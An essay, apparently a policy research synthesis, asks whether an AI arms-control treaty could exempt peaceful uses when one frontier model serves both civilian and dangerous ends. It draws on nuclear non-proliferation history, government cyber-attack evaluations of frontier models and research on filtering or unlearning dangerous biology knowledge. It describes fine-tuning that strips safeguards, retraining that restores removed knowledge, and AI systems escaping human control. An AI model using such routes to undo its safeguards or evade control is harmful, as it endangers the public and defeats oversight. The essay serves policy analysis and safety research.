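# Can an AI agreement exempt peaceful uses when the same frontier model serves civilian and dangerous ends?

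## What a peaceful-use exemption requires

A peaceful-use exemption, or carve-out, is a treaty rule that leaves a controlled technology free for peaceful ends. Arms control agreements usually need one because nearly every technology that serves an army also serves civilians, and governments do not want to give up the civilian uses. It is unclear whether anyone could write such a rule for artificial intelligence (AI). Klyman and Piliero (2024) argued in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear technology has "hard lines" between peaceful and military use, whereas AI has no narrow capability or "mode" that separates peaceful systems from harmful ones. A system that helps scientists synthesise new drugs could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins, and a platform that drafts bulk email for a business could as easily produce disinformation for a network of fake accounts.

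The comparison is with the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which forbids one object and leaves the rest of the technology open. Article I, as printed in the IAEA Bulletin's *Text of the NPT* (1985), identifies that object as "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The five states that had exploded one before 1967 may not pass them on. Every other member promises not to acquire them and lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that its nuclear work is peaceful. In exchange, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. A member may build reactors and even enrich uranium if it admits the inspectors. A similar AI agreement is attractive because a government could renounce something dangerous and keep its drug discovery, tutoring software and industry.

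Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), is modelled on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace and would combine domestic regulation, wide sharing of AI's benefits, and joint limits on what states outside the scheme can buy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" to fill the NPT's role. Both plans control advanced computer chips, but AI has no obvious counterpart to the bomb as the object to forbid. Chips are closer to uranium, an input with innocent uses, and even that comparison is loose. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the nuclear model partly because AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium.

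### How developers make and run a model

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers build one in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, they train the model on very large collections of data, much of it from the internet, using a simple exercise such as predicting the next word. The general patterns it learns are stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

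Fine-tuning is further, cheaper training that adapts an existing model. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper he wrote while at OpenAI, gives a military example: a model that can recognise objects in general after pretraining might, after fine-tuning on satellite and sensor data, detect the movements of an adversary's missiles. Running the finished model to get answers or actions from it is inference. Around a deployed model the developer puts safeguards, meaning refusal training, filters, monitoring and checks on users. (Nuclear diplomats use the same word for the IAEA's inspections and accounting.)

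Two facts about these stages matter for a treaty. The weights fit into fairly small files, so, as Hickey points out, a transfer or theft is hard to notice. Fine-tuning can also undo some of the developer's precautions, and Klyman and Piliero describe the usual guardrails as easy and inexpensive to remove this way. If a developer publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, anyone can do this.

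### Detection and disclosure

Arms control is possible for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), for example, covers nuclear technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two dimensions determine which kinds of dual use undermine arms control.

Distinguishability is how easily an outside observer can tell the civilian use of a technology from the military one. It depends on physical appearance, whether civilian and military versions come out of the same development process, how their owners deploy them, and how fast one can be converted into the other. When distinguishability is low, a state can pass off military use as civilian, so its rivals need more monitoring before they will trust an agreement.

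Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in both the civilian economy and the armed forces. A technology with many uses and a low cost per unit spreads everywhere, and an inspector who comes to look at one use of it will learn about others. High integration therefore makes monitoring more expensive in secrets. Put the two dimensions together and there are four cases:

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
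|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements, with various means of checking | Nuclear technology: agreement, with intrusive inspection |
| **Many uses** | Warships, aircraft: agreements, checked by national intelligence or limited inspection | Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, recent drones: no agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". States there need close inspection but cannot risk what it would reveal. The Cold War talks on anti-satellite weapons are an example. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators in the late 1970s repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned weapons. The Americans regarded the shuttle as civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. Inspection might in principle have settled the matter, but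 in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information inspectors would gain could pose an unacceptable risk to American military and civilian activities in space.

Vaynman and Volpe's data cover 24 technologies in 29 episodes (a technology can change category as it develops). Five episodes fall in the dead zone, and only one of them produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol. The pattern is striking, but they assigned the categories themselves and treat technology as one influence among several. The result is also hard to apply to AI. They left out technologies that merely enable or improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, because states had little to gain from limiting them, yet in their conclusion they describe AI as an enabling technology of this kind. Their forecast that controls on military AI will face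 "insurmountable challenges" is a plausible extrapolation from the theory, but the 29 episodes do not test it.

Vaynman and Volpe disagree with Klyman and Piliero about the top right-hand corner of the table. If nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military uses, those uses should be easy to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe class them as hard to tell apart. Documents support this, including a 1963 American intelligence estimate that described the early plutonium route to a bomb as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". A plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also enrich uranium for weapons.

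One can partly reconcile the two accounts. Klyman and Piliero have in mind countries that import their fuel and agree not to enrich, as in the arrangements the United States pursues with nearly 50 partners. In such a country, an enrichment plant would indeed be a warning sign. But the NPT does not require that promise, and among states that do enrich, inspectors have to distinguish peaceful from military use because the technology is the same for both. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states tolerate inspectors because nuclear facilities are separate from other industries and military forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industry secrets, but did not mention any wider security risk. Close inspection of an AI model's inner workings, however, might reveal something about many other products and military forces. If that is right, an AI agreement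 has to deal with the risk of exposing those secrets as well as the similarity of civilian and military technology, which nuclear diplomacy managed to work around.

### Where a difference might show

Hickey asks how distinguishability changes as a developer builds and releases a foundation model, his term for a large, general-purpose model. He looks at four stages: inputs, capabilities, system uses and deployment.

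The inputs are data, algorithms and computing power. He rates all three poorly, with computing power the best at low to medium. Large training runs use a lot of electricity and water and give off heat, which satellites and other sensors may detect. Only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. An observer might therefore learn that a state is training a large model, but it is harder to learn why, because the same chips can be used to model the climate or simulate a war.

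Civilian and dangerous capabilities become harder to separate as models improve. Long-term planning is useful to both a firm and a general staff, and a model that reasons well about medical diagnosis could help with battlefield triage. Capabilities are also hard to assess. A rival can estimate a missile's range, but testing is the only way to discover a model's abilities, and a little fine-tuning may change them.

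Civilian and military uses become easier to tell apart once someone builds the model into a system with its own software and equipment. Hickey rates their distinguishability as medium for software and high for military hardware. A model may predict the path of an incoming missile, but it cannot shoot the missile down without an interceptor, and interceptors are visible, specialised and costly to adapt. At the last stage, deployment, distinguishability depends on how far civilian and military models diverge. Drones need models that run on board, quickly and on little power, so their models may become quite different from an office assistant. Military planning and weapons research don't have these constraints. Hickey singles out scientific and engineering research as an area where civilian and military models are likely to remain similar.

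All four stages involve conversion cost, which is the time, money and work needed to turn a civilian system to military or harmful use. It includes research on the new application, fitting the model to military equipment, testing it, and making it compatible with what the armed forces already own. High conversion costs make conversion easier to detect, because it takes time and leaves visible signs. Hickey adds a related measure, the conversion rate. If civilian capabilities improve by *x* per cent and military capabilities improve by *y* per cent as a result, the rate is *y*/*x*. When it is close to 1, civilian and military progress are nearly impossible to separate. In July 2024 he judged the rate to be low, since models were too unreliable for most military settings and armies had hardly adopted them. But he expected these barriers to fall, which would weaken any exemption that relied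 on a low rate. For purely digital tasks, which don't require building physical weapons, the conversion cost may already be small.

### The argument in four steps

With these pieces in place, the case against a peaceful-use exemption for AI runs as follows:

1. One frontier model serves both peaceful and dangerous ends.
2. An exemption needs a difference that an outside observer can see between what it permits and what it forbids.
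3. So no peaceful-use exemption is possible for frontier models.
4. So restrictions must fall on development.

That one model serves both ends is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it has hardened. In 2024 Hickey could still describe current models as very limited in their ability to inflict harm. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic restricted access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, several frontier developers have also added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. (Being unable to rule something out is, of course, weaker than having shown it.)

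Whether an exemption requires an observable difference can be tested against past treaties, but the result depends on what "observable" means. If the difference must be visible in the technology from outside, the NPT is a counterexample, since it exists without meeting the requirement. If it is enough that an inspector with access can find the difference, the NPT meets the requirement, and the important question for AI is how much access states would grant.

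Using the same model for civilian and dangerous ends rules out an exemption only if the users, safeguards, equipment, training run and declared purpose are also the same, and if nobody can create a difference between the two uses. Vaynman and Volpe, who described the dead zone, have since proposed creating such a difference, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and enforce common standards, such as verifiable watermarks or distinct hardware, that distinguish military systems from civilian ones. A state could still secretly keep an unmarked military system.

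The last step is also an inference, and it depends on two unstated premises, that some restriction is necessary and that it cannot be placed anywhere else. Klyman and Piliero, who made the "no mode" claim, do not accept the conclusion. They would mainly limit conduct, as Presidents Obama and Xi did in 2015 when they pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations. In their 2023 article, Vaynman and Volpe also lean toward limiting conduct, but they acknowledge the drawback that states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

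### Three meanings of "dangerous"

The argument also uses "danger" to mean at least three different things. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) brought together experts to compare AI with nuclear weapons, and they remarked that AI's risks are less certain and spread more widely across military and civilian settings.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory addresses the danger of military use by states, where the observer is a rival government that wants to know whose forces are gaining. Military uses are not necessarily dangerous, since armies also use AI for supply chains and maintenance, so a treaty would have to specify which military uses it was meant to stop.

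Misuse by individuals is a different problem from misuse by states. The terrorist with a neurotoxin in Klyman and Piliero's example is not part of any state's programme. A government can be sincere about its peaceful purposes while a company on its territory sells access to someone whose purposes are not peaceful, and inspecting the government's intentions would reveal nothing about that customer. The example is also no evidence about whether one state can tell another's military model from its hospital model.

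The system itself can also be a danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty to keep anyone from building AI that surpasses human intelligence, for fear that its developers would endanger humanity. The builder's purpose hardly matters to this danger. A system that escapes human control is just as dangerous if its makers hoped to cure cancer with it, so an exemption for peaceful purposes would fail even if every builder's purpose were known. A treaty that banned military AI and left civilian development free could end military AI without reducing the danger from terrorists or from systems that escape control.

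## Why one model acquires both useful and dangerous abilities

One frontier model can serve both peaceful and dangerous ends because of how developers now train AI. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the developer OpenAI, describes the change from earlier systems, most of which were built for one task or field. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto clearly beat earlier programs at recognising images. About a year later other researchers trained networks to play Atari games by trial and error, and in 2016 AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Developers of these systems had to specify success in advance, with labelled pictures or a game's score, and the systems learned only what improved their results on that measure. An observer who knew that a network had trained only on Go could be fairly sure that it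 could not help anyone make nerve agents.

### From predicting words to solving problems

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text on most of the subjects people write about, so the model can pick up abilities without the developer choosing them beforehand. Knowing some chemistry helps it predict how a sentence in a chemistry textbook ends, and keeping track of what a computer program does helps it predict the next line.

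Skills also transfer from one field to another. Hickey gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which could navigate a map and draw a picture in LaTeX, a typesetting language, although it had not been trained to do either. Because a model may be able to do things nobody set out to teach it, its training records are a poor guide to its abilities. Increased scale has also made models more capable. According to Pruet and colleagues, training the largest models now takes more than ten billion times as much computing power as it did in 2010.

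After pretraining, developers apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This works best where a computer can check the answer, so progress has so far been greatest in mathematics, science and programming. Practice on thousands of hard programming problems also makes a model better at dividing a problem into parts, recognising that an approach has failed and trying another, and these skills are useful in almost any technical work.

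Since autumn 2024, developers have also built models that spend longer reasoning before they answer. Pruet and colleagues point out that many tasks that are impossible for a model at low effort become possible when the user pays for enough computing power. A model's abilities therefore depend partly on the user's budget, and an inspector who tested it with little computing power could underestimate them.

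Commercial incentives also favour models with both useful and dangerous abilities. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, contrast general-purpose models with AI built for a single task. If no industry wants software that optimises the core of a nuclear reactor, nobody is likely to build it. But a company that sells a general-purpose model earns more by making it good at all of mathematics, programming and science, and the model acquires relevant weapons knowledge in the process. A model for spreadsheets or drug discovery, they write, "inherits latent competence in explosives geometry". They infer this competence from how companies make money and do not measure it, but the incentive is real enough.

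One model acquires both kinds of ability because technical projects consist largely of ordinary tasks, such as reading the literature, planning the work, writing code and finding out why the first attempt failed. A vaccine project and a weapons project share most of these tasks, so a developer who makes a model better at them improves it for both. There may be no separate dangerous skill to leave out. The amount of overlap depends on the field, and researchers have measured it best in computer security.

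### Finding flaws in software

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software behave in a way its owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, treats finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits as distinct skills in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), its assessment of Anthropic's restricted model.

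Defenders need to build exploits as well as find flaws. Software that scans code for flaws raises many false alarms, and a good way to check whether a flaw is real is to build an exploit and see if it works. Epoch AI attributes Claude Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at building exploits. Defensive and offensive work diverge only after the model has done the difficult part, when one person writes a repair and another runs the exploit on somebody else's computer without permission.

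Anthropic gave selected companies early access to the model so that they could repair their own software. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI warns that some of this increase may reflect money more than ability, because Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, however, rated the model as equal to elite security researchers.

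The main public evidence on the offensive use of these skills comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes AISI's test "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and works without human help. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", represents a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

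The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck on the office-computing part of Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed both simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, gives results from a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. The number of runs is from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

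| Simulated network | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 (22 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
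| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Scores also depend on how much computing power a model uses while attempting a task. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind the first two simulations, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of computing power raised performance by roughly the same amount, and the gains did not level off within the range tested.

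The targets in these tests were easy, though they have become harder. The first two networks had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no people responding to the intrusion. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that the network was small and had no real users, and that a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

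For a peaceful-use exemption, how the models reached their final score matters more than the score itself. AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, describes the models forming hypotheses, testing them with experiments, combining what they learned and repairing their own tools. None of AISI's earlier simulations had produced this behaviour, which a laboratory would also want from an AI research assistant. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are general-purpose models, and a developer who wanted to remove what made them good at Zero Energy would have to find an ability among these that honest researchers don't need.

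### Troubleshooting in the laboratory

Experiments in biology often fail, and much of a virologist's skill lies in working out why. Virologists learn some of this knowledge in the laboratory and seldom write it down. A vaccine laboratory needs it, and so would anyone who wanted to grow a dangerous virus.

The Virology Capabilities Test is meant to measure the overlap between useful and dangerous abilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, written and reviewed by virology experts. The experts left out explicitly hazardous material, so the questions cover work that is useful in its own right but could also serve a weapons project. Of the questions, 172 require interpreting an image. Human experts scored 21.1% on the other 107.

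A score that low shows that the questions are hard and probably also that virologists specialise. "Better than the experts" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds, because a model could double the human score and still get more than half of the answers wrong.

The same report describes a companion test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which focuses on organisms that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. Its topics include isolating viruses, growing tissue and troubleshooting experiments. The two tests differ mainly in the organisms they cover, and the laboratory skills overlap heavily. If a model learned those skills from harmless viruses, it could presumably apply most of them to dangerous ones.

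By the end of 2025, AI models outperformed PhD-level researchers on written tests of scientific knowledge in biology and chemistry, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's summary of the institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report. The summary added that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach.

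The best contrary evidence is a randomised trial in which Hong and colleagues (2026) assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from AI models of mid-2025. In the group with AI, 5.2% achieved the main outcome, compared with 6.6% in the group without. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people with AI and five without. So a model can do well on written questions without enabling a beginner to do the laboratory work, which is a reason for caution about every score in this field.

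But the trial had so few successes in either group that it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The models it used were also more than a year old by late 2026, and no comparable trial has used newer ones.

More importantly, the trial measured how much the models help, not whether useful help can be separated from harmful help. Novices who got no measurable benefit in the laboratory would have got none if they had been working on a vaccine either. If better models do start to help beginners with laboratory work, nothing in the trial suggests that they will help only those with good intentions.

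### Whether the abilities rise together

If the same sub-skills underlie useful and dangerous work, a model that is better at one should usually be better at the other. Statisticians examine claims of this kind with factor analysis, which asks whether a few hidden variables can account for the scores of many models on many tests. With a single hidden variable, the score *s* of model *i* on test *j* is

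*s*ᵢⱼ = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*g*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *g*ᵢ is the model's general ability, *a*ⱼ reflects how easy the test is, *b*ⱼ is how strongly the test depends on general ability, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the unexplained remainder. If dangerous abilities come with general ability, *b* should be large and *e* small on tests of dangerous capabilities. A limit on dangerous abilities would then, in practice, limit general ability too.

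Epoch AI similarly merges the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. For its study of Mythos Preview, it combined about fifteen security benchmarks into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index measures how fast models are improving at security, but it doesn't explain why. Researchers can calculate an index from any set of tests, whether or not a common factor lies behind the results, and all of these tests came from one field.

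Models have improved at similar rates in cybersecurity and software engineering, which is some evidence that useful and dangerous abilities grow together. AISI measures security tasks by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the newest models then exceeded that trend. For software engineering, data from the research organisation METR imply a doubling every 4.2 months. AISI's estimate is rough, however. It rests on few models and only six tasks of eight hours or more, and in November 2025 AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months.

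Hacking and programming are also similar skills, so the link between them is weak evidence about chemistry or biology. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's summary covers all of these fields. Success on apprentice-level security tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Over about two years, success on hour-long software tasks rose from below 5% to more than 40%, and models came to outperform PhD-level researchers on the science tests. However, the fact that these abilities improved over the same period does not show that they have a common cause.

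Even within computer security, the evidence is mixed on whether a model that jumps ahead on one skill also jumps ahead on others. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in developing exploits, but could not tell how large an advance it was in finding vulnerabilities, partly because earlier models were already good at that and partly because no adequate benchmark existed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra did better in every tier except the top one, where neither model solved any challenge, but the size of its gain varied. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones.

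The abilities seem to rise together loosely. The case is good for programming and hacking and plausible for the sciences, but none of these comparisons establishes a single common factor. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether developers could separate the abilities, because so far they have mostly tried to improve everything at once. For example, a developer who filtered dangerous biology out of the training data might produce a model whose virology scores fell far below what its general ability predicts, which would appear in the equation as a large negative *e*.

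### Differences between fields

How much an inseparable ability matters depends on what else a weapon requires. Nuclear weapons are at one extreme because a bomb needs fissile material, and making it takes large facilities or gives off emissions that others can detect. A general-purpose model may learn much of the relevant physics and engineering along with civilian science, but it can't supply the material. Allison and Herzog note that inspectors have long concentrated on fissile material because final assembly can happen in a small laboratory and is hard to observe. A treaty can still control uranium and plutonium regardless of what information a chatbot can provide about them.

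Allison and Herzog worry that this protection will weaken, because AI might help design enrichment plants and, combined with 3D printing, help make parts that export controls now keep out of reach. They cite Montgomery's counterargument that states have often struggled to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, but reply that commercial AI is so common that most states will already have people who know how to use it. Their simulations of a race between concealment and detection start with detection well ahead, at 50 points to 20 on a scale they devised, and they present the model as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. For now the physical constraint holds, so an AI agreement could leave much of the nuclear risk to existing controls.

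Chemical and biological weapons fall somewhere in between. Software for drug discovery can propose toxic molecules as well as medicines, but somebody still has to obtain the ingredients and make the substance. Biological work requires suitable equipment and practical skill, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that in 2025 hands-on work was still a serious obstacle for beginners. These barriers are less reassuring than the nuclear one because the equipment is common in civilian laboratories and models might come to teach hands-on skill. A trained biologist with a laboratory has already overcome most of these barriers and may need only the knowledge.

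Computer security has hardly any such gap, because a working exploit is text and is itself the weapon. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes nearly the opposite of the biology trial, although RAND also calls for tests with active defenders. An attacker still has to get into the network and evade the people monitoring it. The attacker also needs a model without effective safeguards, but this obstacle may not last long. The National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models, which anyone can download, to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities during 2027, citing AISI's finding that such models trail the frontier by four to six months.

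## Removing dangerous abilities from a model

Useful and dangerous abilities may rise together partly because developers have seldom tried to keep them apart. If a developer could build a frontier model with knowledge of medicine and programming but none of weapons, a treaty could permit that model and forbid ordinary frontier models. The exemption would then depend on a technical difference that inspectors could in principle look for. Researchers have tried several ways to build such a model, mostly with biology as the dangerous subject, and some results are better than one might expect.

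### Erasing knowledge after training

The cheapest method would be to train a model on everything and erase the dangerous knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. One well-known technique, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes the model on two collections of text. It pushes the model's internal calculations towards a random pattern on the text the model should forget, and keeps them close to what they were on the other collection. The resulting model does badly on the dangerous subject and roughly as well as before on everything else.

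But the knowledge returns quickly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI and AISI, reports that a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning (small adjustments of the weights), or fewer, can undo the existing techniques for making a model resist tampering. In the study's own tests, a related technique called circuit breaking soon failed even under fine-tuning on general Wikipedia articles. A likely reason is that fine-tuning changes how a model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place, so an "unlearned" model would still contain most of what made it dangerous.

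### Keeping dangerous text out of the training data

Nobody can recover knowledge from a model that never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by removing text about dual-use biology from training data, then training models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on what remained. Before filtering, the data consisted of about 410 million web documents, plus a smaller, more scientific collection for the last stage of training.

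The researchers began with 15,231 scientific papers on the subjects they wanted to remove. A language model picked out 6,178 technical terms from these papers to form a blocklist. The strong version of the filter removed every document that contained two or more of the terms. In the weaker version, a small classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) read those documents and kept the ones it judged harmless. The researchers then trained each model on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Even the version of the filter that used the most computing power added less than 1% to what training required.

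They tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions. The questions cover "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. They dropped 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

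| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with classifier in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder version. They kept half or more of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing on ordinary multiple-choice questions, though some of that may be test-taking skill. Filtering hardly changed general ability. But the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with. By comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size, scored 65% on the same multiple-choice questions.

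The more impressive result is how well the ignorance lasted. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the very papers they had tried to exclude, for 10,000 steps, and the models held out over ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training. (The researchers also tried mixing false biology into the training data, which did no better than filtering and often made the models score higher.)

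They admit that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took 17 hours on two chips. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be finding good training text, since the WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000 to assemble. That cost might stop a lone terrorist, but a government could easily afford it and employs experts who could write better text.

### The harmless documents that go too

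On a test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the dangerous documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it caught were dangerous (its precision). In the real training data, it removed 8.4% of all documents, or about 35 million.

Probably more than 56% of those 35 million documents were harmless, because over a third of the test set was dangerous and dangerous documents are much rarer on the web. When O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier, at a less cautious setting, to choose which documents to remove, they removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the blocklist alone removed.

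A sample of the blocklist includes "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "antimicrobial surfaces", which shows what sort of text was lost. The filter caught only pages with at least two listed terms, but a page about vaccines could easily have two. The general tests would not reveal much of this damage. The researchers left questions on virology and medical genomics out of their test of harmless biology because these overlapped too much with what they had tried to remove. That is reasonable for their purpose, but virology is one of the subjects a state would most want a peaceful exemption to protect.

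### Filtering words instead of documents

An article on hydroponic farming may mention salmonella in one sentence. A document filter must keep or remove the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, so that the model could learn from the rest of a document.

The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep. They first labelled a sample of text token by token, using a tool that detects which concepts are active inside a larger model. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the training data to find the medical tokens. They either replaced each medical token with a blank marker or let the model read it without learning to predict it. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

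They express the effect as a slowdown. Suppose a model trained on filtered data with computing power *C* makes a certain amount of error when it predicts medical text, and an unfiltered model reaches the same error with less computing power, *C′*. The slowdown is *C*/*C′*. For the largest models, it was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. The model trained with token removal knew about as much medicine as an ordinary model given one seven-thousandth of the training, and it scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Its performance fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects.

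The slowdown also grew with model size, which is the most encouraging result in this literature for anyone who wants a peaceful frontier model. Whether filtering scales the same way for biological design models is an open question, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The retraining results are less encouraging. Restoring medical ability took 13 times as much text after token removal as after RMU, but the retraining needed became a smaller share of the original training as models grew. Converting a frontier model could therefore cost its developer little compared with what it had already spent on the model.

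The method depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of them, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this somewhat weakens everything else the model learns. Rathi and Radford also got their labels from models far more capable than the ones they trained, which the developer of a frontier model cannot do.

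Medicine is probably easy to filter out too, because it has its own vocabulary and journals. But a treaty needs to separate peaceful from dangerous knowledge within virology, and Rathi and Radford themselves write that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information.

### Confining knowledge to one part of the model

Another approach is designed for the fact that labeling will miss some dangerous text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on all the text, steered the dangerous knowledge into a small set of weights, and deleted those weights at the end. Their method is called Selective Gradient Masking. A gradient is the set of adjustments that training makes to the weights after each batch of text, and masking sets some of those adjustments to zero.

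It works like this:

1. **Split the weights.** Before training, the developer reserves some weights in every layer for the dangerous subject. The rest are for everything else.
2. **Mask during training.** When the model reads text labelled dangerous, only the reserved weights change. When it reads text labelled safe, the reserved weights are switched off, so the model learns to manage without them. Text with no clear label changes all the weights in the normal way.
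3. **Delete.** After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in a subject, more text on that subject mostly changes those same weights, even when nobody has labelled it. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one test they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million tokens of it. Less Spanish leaked into the remaining weights as they increased the model from 8 million to 64 million weights.

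In a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped only the articles labelled biology, and a strict one, which also dropped several related subjects. Then they retrained each model until its knowledge of biology matched that of a model trained on all the articles.

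| Method | What it removed | Biology text needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | Biology, by deleting weights | 92 million tokens |
| Strict filter | Biology, medicine and health, chemistry, earth and environment | 92 million tokens |
| Weak filter | Biology | 85 million tokens |
| RMU | Biology, after training | 13 million tokens |

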